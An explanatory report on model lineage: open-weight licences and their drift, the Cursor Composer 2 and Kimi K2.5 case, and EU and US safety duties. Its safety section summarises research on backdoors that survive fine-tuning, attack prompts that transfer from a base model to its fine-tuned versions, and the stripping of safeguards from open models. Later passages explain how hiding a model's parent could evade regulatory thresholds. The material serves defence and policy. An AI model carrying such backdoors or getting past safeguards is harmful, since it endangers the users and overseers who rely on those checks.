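Open-model licences are usually written as if the developer holds copyright in the weights, but no court has settled whether it does. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), citing work by Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, considers weights less likely than source code to qualify for copyright, because copyright requires a human author. A developer could point out that people choose the data, the architecture and the training settings, but an automatic procedure calculates the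 value of each weight.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* takes a more confident view. It treats a model as a software component and notes that courts have enforced the conditions of open-source software licences through copyright. Jewitt's team cites a Court of Milan ruling in which a company that broke such a licence lost its permission retroactively, making its sales infringing. These precedents help a model's developer only if copyright protects weights as well as code. A release usually includes some code and documentation that people wrote, but anyone can take the weights alone and run them with other software.

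Without copyright, the developer would have to rely mainly on contract. Copyright can be enforced against everyone, but a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Under Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025), a person agrees by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the model. A company that clicked the button has plainly agreed, but someone who downloaded a renamed copy from a stranger, with no licence attached, can argue that they never agreed because they had no way of knowing the terms.

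Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover its older Gemma models, have a similar acceptance clause. Google also defines Gemma as these models "regardless of the source that you obtained it from". A copy from another website is therefore still Gemma, but that definition cannot bind someone who never accepted the terms.

Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 has no acceptance clause. It grants permission to use the model on certain conditions, so it seems to depend more heavily on copyright than a licence with such a clause would. A person who needs no permission to copy the weights has less reason to meet the conditions, although a court might still decide that someone who knew the terms had agreed to them.

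Websites that host models can also enforce a licence without waiting for a court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed a fine-tuned singing model of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Its staff judged that the model's political use violated a clause in the custom licence of one of its components. The removal required only that the model contained the component and that the host was willing to act, and nobody had to establish that the clause would hold up in court.

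### What each licence treats as a derivative

The Llama, Gemma and Kimi licences all cover fine-tuned models, but they differ on students trained on a model's outputs.

| | Llama 4 | Older Gemma models | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a derivative | None | Detailed | None |
| Model trained on outputs | Name must begin with "Llama" | A derivative, if the aim is to perform like Gemma | Not mentioned |
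| Notices | Licence copy, notice file and "Built with Llama" | Licence copy, notice file and a notice on changed files | Copyright and permission notice |
| Large companies | Separate licence above 700 million monthly users | No special condition | Separate agreement for some, and display of "Kimi K3" for others |
| Restrictions on use | Meta's use policy | Google's use policy, which distributors must pass on | Applicable law |

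Google's definition is the broadest. It includes any model made by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights or outputs "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma". It names both distillation and training on synthetic data, without the distinction that Cisco's technical definition makes between them. The outputs themselves are not derivatives, and Google claims no rights in them.

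The words "in order to" mean that whether a model is a derivative depends partly on the developer's purpose. Training a general chatbot on Gemma's answers probably makes a derivative, but training a spam filter on the same answers probably does not. A statistical test might show that a model learned from Gemma, but evidence of the purpose would have to come from elsewhere, such as the developer's documents or the product itself.

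Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says that a model trained on synthetic data from Llama might not be based on Llama or incorporate it. In that case, the developer does not have to display "Built with Llama", but must still put "Llama" at the start of the model's name if it distributes the model. Distillation can therefore create a duty under the licence even where the licensor does not call the student model a derivative.

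Whether a licence allows outputs to be used for training also depends on the version of Llama. According to the same page, the licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 restricted the use of outputs to train other models, while those for Llama 3.1 and later allow it with the right attribution. An investigator who proves only that a student learned from "a Llama model" therefore hasn't shown which rule applies. Closely related models are often hard to distinguish with behavioural tests, so the investigator may be unable to tell whether the teacher was Llama 3 or Llama 3.1.

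K3's licence permits creating "derivative works" but does not define the term. A fine-tuned copy is surely a derivative work, but a student model with fresh weights, trained on K3's outputs, is much more doubtful because the licence does not mention outputs as a source of new models.

The size conditions depend on a company's user numbers and revenue, which cannot be learned by examining a model. Meta's limit of 700 million users applies to the month before Llama 4's release, so a company that grew past it later does not need a separate licence. Under Moonshot's terms, a company that sells access to language models, and whose group earns more than $20 million over any twelve months, needs a separate agreement before it uses K3 commercially. A product that uses K3 must display the name "Kimi K3" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Neither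 K3 condition applies to purely internal use, or to use through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners.

#### Closed services and their outputs

Companies that keep their weights private rely on terms of service. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and SpaceXAI all forbid customers to use model outputs to build competing models. The essay argues that a customer who breaks these terms cannot defend the distillation as reverse engineering. Someone who buys a machine may take it apart, but a customer of an online service may only use its outputs on stated conditions. The essay also argues that hiding the distillation brings it closer to theft.

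This argument is strongest against the account holder and much weaker against a developer who trains on chatbot answers that other people posted online, since that developer may never have accepted the terms. Anthropic's allegation against Moonshot concerns accounts, so it would fit a contract claim if Anthropic could prove who controlled them.

Copyright seems less useful here. A participant in *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on an open-source forum, points out that copyright law does not clearly treat a distilled model as a derivative work. Developers who train on copyrighted text do not usually take on its licence terms for the same reason. An AI company that defends its own training on other people's books would find it awkward to claim that training on its chatbot's answers creates a derivative of the chatbot. Another argument in the discussion is that a licence could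 impose a duty on distilled models by contract, which avoids the copyright question but again binds only those who agreed.

### Three generations of one model

Suppose Ana fine-tunes Llama 4 to answer legal questions and publishes the result as Llama-Lex. Ben averages its weights with those of another fine-tuned Llama 4, calls the merged model LexMerge, and publishes it under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence. He does not mention Llama. Cora's company downloads LexMerge and sells a product that uses it.

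Ana has to provide a copy of Meta's licence and the notice file, display "Built with Llama", and begin the model's name with "Llama". As between her and Meta, she owns her modifications, so she can set terms for those, but she acquires no rights in the original model.

Ben owes Meta the same things Ana does, and has provided none of them. He also owes Ana whatever her own terms require, if they are enforceable. The Apache label does not change this, because he can license only what he has the right to license. If he only averaged two models, his own contribution may be little more than choosing the proportions.

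Cora's position depends on whether Meta has copyright in the weights, which is unsettled. If it does, her company needs Meta's permission, even if she made an honest mistake about Ben's label. If Meta has only a contract, it has a good claim against Ben, who received the licence with Ana's model, but a doubtful one against Cora, who never saw the licence. That changes if Meta writes to her and she keeps using the model, because she can no longer say she did not know the terms.

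Cora probably cannot recover her losses from Ben either. Apache 2.0 disclaims any warranty of title or non-infringement, so Ben never promised that he had the right to give her the model. Her cheapest solution may be to add the missing notices and accept Meta's licence. However, Meta could refuse her a licence if her corporate group had more than 700 million monthly users just before Llama 4's release.

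A comparison of weights would probably link LexMerge to Llama 4 easily, since both of its parents were fine-tuned from Llama 4. This would defeat any claim by Ben that he trained LexMerge from scratch. But a contract claim against Cora would depend on what she knew, which the comparison would not show.

If the base were a Gemma model, Google would require Ana to bind Ben to its use restrictions in an enforceable agreement, and Ben to do the same with Cora. If Ben dropped the terms, he would breach his own obligations and break the chain of contracts meant to reach Cora. If the base were Kimi K3, Ben could grant a sublicence, but he would have to keep Moonshot's notice and could not exempt Cora from the conditions on large companies.

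### How often licences change along a chain

Cases like Ben's seem to be common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compared the licences of parent and child models on Hugging Face and found that changes tend to run from restrictive or commercial licences towards permissive and copyleft ones. (A copyleft licence requires people who distribute modified versions to keep the same terms.) The study put the licences in an order that 84% of the changes followed, compared with about half if the changes had been random. Careless labelling alone is therefore very unlikely to explain the pattern, since it should make licences stricter about as often as looser.

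In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found that developers removed restrictive terms in 35.5% of links between a model and an application by using a permissive licence. In a 2026 study, they followed 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Among the 87,639 chains with a licence at every stage, 37.5% lost at least one type of licence along the way.

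Permissive terms survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, while each type of licence with stronger obligations survived in fewer than 7%. Licences written specifically for AI models, such as Llama's, were especially likely to be dropped at the last step, where only 4.2% of applications kept them. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence that prohibits certain uses, but 314 of the 321 applications that use it and declare a licence did not keep that type of licence.

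Jewitt and colleagues compared licence labels, so these figures do not measure how often people break licences. An application's label normally describes its own code. A program that downloads StarCoder when a user runs it can have a permissive licence for its code without relicensing the model. Most software on GitHub that declares a licence uses a permissive one, so permissive terms would appear to "survive" even if no developer looked at the dataset's licence. The sample is also unusual, because only 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training data. Licence changes between parent and child models are better evidence of a problem, since a fine-tuned model usually contains altered copies of its parent's weights.

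A derived model may legitimately carry a looser licence than its parent if the same developer made both, because a developer can license its own models however it likes. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta distilled Glimmer from its Muse model and released it under Apache 2.0. Two months later it released the much larger Muse Spark Open under a licence with "limited commercial terms", according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). If an outsider had distilled a Muse model and released the result under Apache 2.0, the choice of licence would have needed more explanation.

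Publishers also neglect the conditions of permissive licences, which usually require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that 95.8% of the permissively labelled models it examined lacked the full text. Only 5.75% of applications kept the notice of a model that had supplied both the text and a notice. Proving that a model descends from a permissively licensed one may therefore also reveal a breach, though usually one that is easy to fix.

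### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 Cursor launched a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor did not mention in its announcement that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. VentureBeat reports that a developer known as Fynn found out within hours by sending Cursor's network traffic through a program on his own computer that let him read it. One request contained the model's internal name, which referred to Kimi.

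According to *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, the model ID also indicated the training method and version. This was good evidence because Cursor had apparently chosen the ID for its own use, with no reason to mislead anyone. But Cursor could easily have removed it, as Fynn's comment, "at least rename the model ID," pointed out.

Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, then compared the tokenizers and found them identical. He concluded that Composer 2 was "almost certainly" a further fine-tuned version of Moonshot's model. A matching tokenizer is weak evidence by itself, but this match was consistent with the internal name. Du publicly asked Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell why the company was not respecting the licence or paying fees.

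Cursor soon confirmed the descent, so that part of the accusation was correct. Its vice president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. If so, Cursor may be justified in presenting Composer 2 as a substantial achievement, but the model is still descended from Kimi K2.5.

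The accusation about the licence did not hold up. Moonshot's official Kimi account said that Cursor had used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. One of Moonshot's senior researchers had correctly identified the parent model but apparently did not know that Cursor had permission to use it. He could not have learned this from his technical evidence, because the permission was in a commercial agreement and left no trace in the model.

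It is less clear whether Cursor should have displayed Kimi's name. Willison (2026) quotes the original Kimi K2 licence, which required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name. If K2.5's licence had the same condition, Cursor may well have met the revenue threshold, since VentureBeat put the company's value at $29.3 billion. But a commercial agreement can replace the terms of a public licence. Moonshot's later licence for K3 explicitly makes a similar exception, excusing customers of its certified partners from displaying the name.

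Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the company should have mentioned Kimi in the launch post and said it would be clearer about the origins of future models, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor has since released Composer 2.5 and begun training new models from scratch. Cursor may therefore not depend on Moonshot's weights for much longer.

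## What lineage means for safety duties

A developer who fine-tunes a model inherits any hidden or dangerous behaviour it has, along with the effects of its safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In experiments, fine-tuning has often failed to remove hidden behaviour but has easily undone safety training.

### What a fine-tuned model inherits

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular place name, and then does something an attacker chose, such as transferring money. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that backdoors planted in models that operate software tools survived fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples.

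Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers. In 115 experiments on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, they trained a second backdoor into a model that already had one, hoping to displace the first. This erased the first backdoor about 56% of the time. In the other cases, the first trigger still had some effect, though sometimes it set off the second backdoor's action instead. Training the model to ignore the second trigger then removed nearly all the backdoors that had survived. The 56% figure does not show how many backdoors ordinary fine-tuning would remove, because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't involve planting a second one.

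Fine-tuned models also inherit weaknesses that nobody planted. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studied adversarial prompts, which are designed to get past a model's refusals. Prompts developed against a pretrained model worked better on its fine-tuned versions than prompts developed against unrelated models did. A company that fine-tunes an open model and keeps the result private is therefore less protected than it may think, because attackers can develop their prompts on the open model.

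Safety training is much less durable. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Meta model and a small Mistral model on two ordinary question-and-answer datasets, then tested the models with 440 harmful requests. For all four combinations of model and data, the fine-tuned version complied with substantially more of the requests than the original, although the new data contained nothing harmful.

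The amount of damage varied by chance. In the most extreme case, fine-tuning runs that differed only in random seed produced models that complied with from 73% to 82% of the requests. A safety test of one fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence about another, even if the developer used the same data for both.

When Fraser's team fine-tuned a model on its own answers to the same questions, it lost much less of its safety training. The damage therefore seems to come mostly from the new content rather than from fine-tuning itself. Earlier research reviewed in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) suggests that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and a small share of the weights, which would help explain why it is so easily undone.

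People can also remove it on purpose. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) reports that researchers defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 open models they tested. *TamperBench* (2026), which describes the testing tool, reports that current defences against such tampering were largely unsuccessful.

A developer therefore cannot reuse a parent's safety tests for its descendant, but should assume that the descendant has the parent's known flaws until a test shows otherwise. Flaws can survive training that removes safeguards, probably in part because ordinary training data rarely includes a backdoor's trigger, so training on it doesn't teach the model to respond to the trigger differently. The same data usually contains thousands of examples of answering a question and few of refusing one. Wrongly assuming that a safeguard remains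 is also worse than wrongly assuming that a flaw does, because it may lead to harm rather than an unnecessary test.

The evidence about distilled students is thinner. Chang and colleagues cite research in which specially constructed backdoors passed from teacher to student. Other traits can pass through subliminal learning. A known flaw in the teacher is therefore a good reason to test the student, even if the student started from fresh weights.

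### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it and offers it under its own name. The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to fall in this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations.

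The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A rough indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

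For example, if the base model took $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, the threshold is $10^{24}$. A company that continues pretraining with $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations becomes a provider, while one that uses $0.8 \times 10^{24}$ normally does not. The new provider has to document only its own changes and data. But if the base model has systemic risk, the new provider also takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model.

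If a modifier doesn't know how much computation training the base model took and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold.

| What the modifier knows about the base model | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| Training took $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations | $10^{24}$ |
| Computation unknown, systemic risk | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Computation unknown, no systemic risk | $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ |

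Oddly, if the computation used to train the base model is unknown, someone who modifies it using $10^{24}$ operations becomes a provider if the base model has no systemic risk, but not if it does. The Commission made the threshold relative because the same change takes more computation on a larger model.

Computation is a poor measure of lost safety training. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each token of training. If Fraser's examples average 200 tokens, fine-tuning a seven-billion-weight model on all 14,624 of them five times takes about $6 \times 10^{17}$ operations, roughly 50,000 times less than the lowest threshold in the table. The European Commission could still decide that such a modification had significantly changed the systemic risk, since the one-third figure is only indicative. But the Commission's *General FAQ* describes the figure as a high threshold that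 most fine-tuning will not reach. A developer who removes a model's safeguards with light fine-tuning will therefore probably not become the provider of the modified model, although other parts of the Act may apply to a product that uses it.

Each modification in a series can also stay below the threshold while the total exceeds it. Suppose one company adds $0.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations to the base model in the example, and a second company adds the same amount to the result. Together they have added 60% of the original computation, but each has added less than a third.

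The Commission treats everything that a provider itself does to a model after the start of the main pretraining run as part of the same model. Ai2's Olmo 3 base model and the reasoning models Ai2 built from it would therefore count as one model under EU law, although a record of their lineage would list them separately. A regulator who asks for the documentation of "the model" may need to specify which version.

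The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

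#### When the parent is unknown or denied

The substitute thresholds help a modifier who does not know how much computation the parent took. They are less useful to someone who does not know what the parent was, for example because they downloaded a renamed copy. That person may be unable to tell whether the parent has systemic risk, and therefore which of the two thresholds applies. The thresholds differ by a factor of 100.

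A company that hides its model's parent may escape safety duties. Suppose it takes an open model trained with $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations and adds $8 \times 10^{24}$ of its own. That is more than a third of the original compute (about $6.7 \times 10^{24}$), so the company becomes a provider with systemic-risk duties. If it claims to have trained the model from scratch, it will report only $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below the $10^{25}$ threshold. The Commission can still designate a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities, but comparing the two models' weights could expose the false claim more directly.

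A company that made only a small change to a model has less to gain from the same lie. If it claims the whole model as its own work, it may become the model's provider and take on duties it would not otherwise have had.

The Act's exemption for open-source models makes honest mistakes more likely. Providers who release models under a free and open-source licence do not have to supply documentation to companies that build on them, unless the models have systemic risk. These are the models that outsiders can most easily modify. The Commission does not count a licence as open-source if it requires companies with many users to get separate permission, so Llama 4's licence should not qualify. A descendant of Llama 4 falsely labelled Apache 2.0 might still appear exempt.

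### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that trains a base model with $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations and then uses $3 \times 10^{25}$ for reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, although neither stage passes the threshold alone. The developer must publish a new transparency report before or when it releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

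The definition is less clear when one company modifies another's model. It seems to count the original training run no matter who carried it out, so even a lightly fine-tuned version of an open model trained with $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations would be a frontier model. But the duties fall on whoever trained the frontier model, and it is uncertain whether light fine-tuning makes a company its trainer.

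Unlike the Commission's guidelines, SB 53 has no substitute figure for the computation used to train an unknown parent model, so a company that cannot identify the parent cannot calculate the total. A company that conceals the parent can leave out that computation and report just its own, which may be far below $10^{26}$ operations.

SB 53's definition also does not mention distillation, so a student with fresh weights seems to be judged only by the computation used to train it. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 instead treated a student distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computation for it cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The June text is therefore more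 useful as an example of how a law can cover distillation than as a guide to current duties.

How a clause like that applies depends heavily on which model was the teacher. Two developers could spend the same amount training a student model and have different duties because only one used a frontier model as the teacher. If that developer denied using it, the denial would be hard to disprove without the developer's training records.

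### Rules based on a model's country of origin

Some governments restrict models according to where their developers are based. Texas, for example, banned DeepSeek from government devices in January 2025. Such rules can serve several purposes, including keeping data away from a foreign company, avoiding hidden flaws in its models and denying it business.

Chang and colleagues argue that different purposes require different evidence. Who operates a model matters for data risks, and its lineage matters for inherited flaws. For sanctions or industrial policy, the publisher's nationality may be the right test.

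A single country label can therefore overstate or understate a model's risk. A ban on models from Chinese publishers would exclude a Qwen model running on an isolated computer, even though it cannot send data to China from there. The same ban would allow NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which could have inherited a flaw from Alibaba's weights.

CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Qwen has "no memory of Tiananmen Square", a trait that might worry a buyer. An American model built from Qwen might have the same gap, or its developer might have trained the gap away. A buyer who knows the model's lineage knows what to test for, but still has to run the test.

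A government could instead ban models by lineage, but it would have to decide what counts as lineage. A ban on every model trained on text from a Chinese model might include some that NVIDIA built on its own weights, because NVIDIA has used Qwen to generate synthetic data. If the ban covered only inherited weights, it would miss a model distilled entirely from a Chinese one.

Banning models by lineage would also discourage disclosure. Cisco says it could compare Nemotron and Qwen only because NVIDIA had documented which models it built on Qwen. If a company could lose its government customers by disclosing this, it would have a reason to disclose less next time. Requiring extra testing instead would give companies less reason to hide a model's parent.

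### Finding the descendants of a flawed model

When researchers find a serious flaw in a widely used model, its users need to know which other models to check. Cisco warns that an inventory organised by publisher may miss descendants released by other companies. A search by lineage would start at the checkpoint where the flaw first appeared and cover all its descendants. It could skip models that branched off earlier, because they cannot have inherited the flaw.

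The stated records come first because they are easy to search, but they are incomplete. Suppose a flawed model has 1,000 descendants on Hugging Face, and the records list it as an ancestor for only 300 of them. A comparison of weights that detects 95% of the other 700 would find 665 and miss 35. If the test also flags 0.1% of unrelated models, it would produce about 2,900 false positives among 2.9 million repositories, more than four times the number of descendants it found.

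That is acceptable for a safety search, though it would be a poor basis for 3,565 accusations of copying. The next step is only to test each flagged model for the flaw, which is simple if the researchers know the trigger. If missing an affected model is 19 times as bad as testing an unaffected one, the test is worthwhile whenever the probability of descent exceeds 5%. Cisco's policy of labelling ambiguous pairs "independent" would exclude many of the models that most need checking.

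The record should include the result of each test along with the lineage. A descendant may have lost the flaw, so users should not have to abandon it because of its ancestry alone. But one clean result may not be enough. When Huang and colleagues examined a model whose backdoor no longer worked, they found traces of the trigger in its internal calculations. The traces do not show that the backdoor would return, but they are a reason to test again after further training.

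Lineage can also help when nobody knows the trigger. Ogawa and colleagues cite a method of detecting backdoors that relies on the base model's weights and is less accurate without them. The method subtracts the base from the fine-tuned model and examines the difference. But if the base already had the backdoor, subtracting the base would remove most of the evidence. An investigator would then need an ancestor from before someone planted the backdoor, and could find one only if the lineage goes back far enough.

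Many descendants are not public. A company may have fine-tuned the flawed model for its own staff, or may sell access to a descendant without naming the base model. Searching Hugging Face will not find these models, and black-box tests can miss them. Their operators would have to check their own records, so Cisco recommends that companies ask vendors about base models, teacher models and training data before deploying anything.

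### The museum rule on antiquities

Museums have faced a similar problem with antiquities, because looters rarely provide honest records. The Association of Art Museum Directors, whose members lead major North American museums, says that museums normally should not acquire an ancient work unless research shows that it left its probable country of discovery before 1970 or was legally exported later. The date comes from a 1970 UNESCO convention against illicit trade in cultural property. A museum can make an exception for a work with incomplete records, but should then publish what it knows so that anyone with a claim can come forward.

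Under this rule, a museum can decline a vase whose seller cannot show where it has been, even if nobody has proved that it was looted. A hospital or government agency could likewise decline any model whose developer will not document its parent models.

The main argument for such a rule is that a developer can name the parent in a minute, while an outsider may not be able to identify it at all. Developers lose little by omitting the parent, as most publishers on Hugging Face do. Large customers could change that by refusing to buy undocumented models. They would give up less than a museum that turns down an undocumented ancient vase, because the vase is unique and a model usually has a substitute.

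Records are often missing for innocent reasons, so a strict rule requiring them would exclude many harmless models. Small developers would suffer most, since they may have built on a model whose publisher left no records. Museums have had the same difficulty with lawfully exported works whose papers have since disappeared.

The rule would also give people a reason to falsify records, as John Drewe did to sell forged paintings. It would have less effect on supply than it does in the antiquities trade. Looters dig for money, so they have less reason to dig if museums stop buying, but many model publishers charge nothing and would lose no income if a hospital declined their models.

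Publicly naming a model's parent also creates a security risk. In the attack that Tan and colleagues studied, the attacker has to know which public model the target came from. A developer could reduce this risk by naming the parent only to customers and regulators, but researchers searching for the descendants of a flawed model would then need help from those customers and regulators.

The case for the rule is strongest where a hidden flaw could do serious harm, such as in hospitals, public agencies and power networks. Buyers there could require a signed record of the model's parent models, and accept a comparison of weights when an honest developer cannot supply one. They would still need to test the delivered model, because even a fully documented model may have lost its parent's safety training. A start date announced in advance would give developers time to begin keeping records without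 penalising them for models they have already released.
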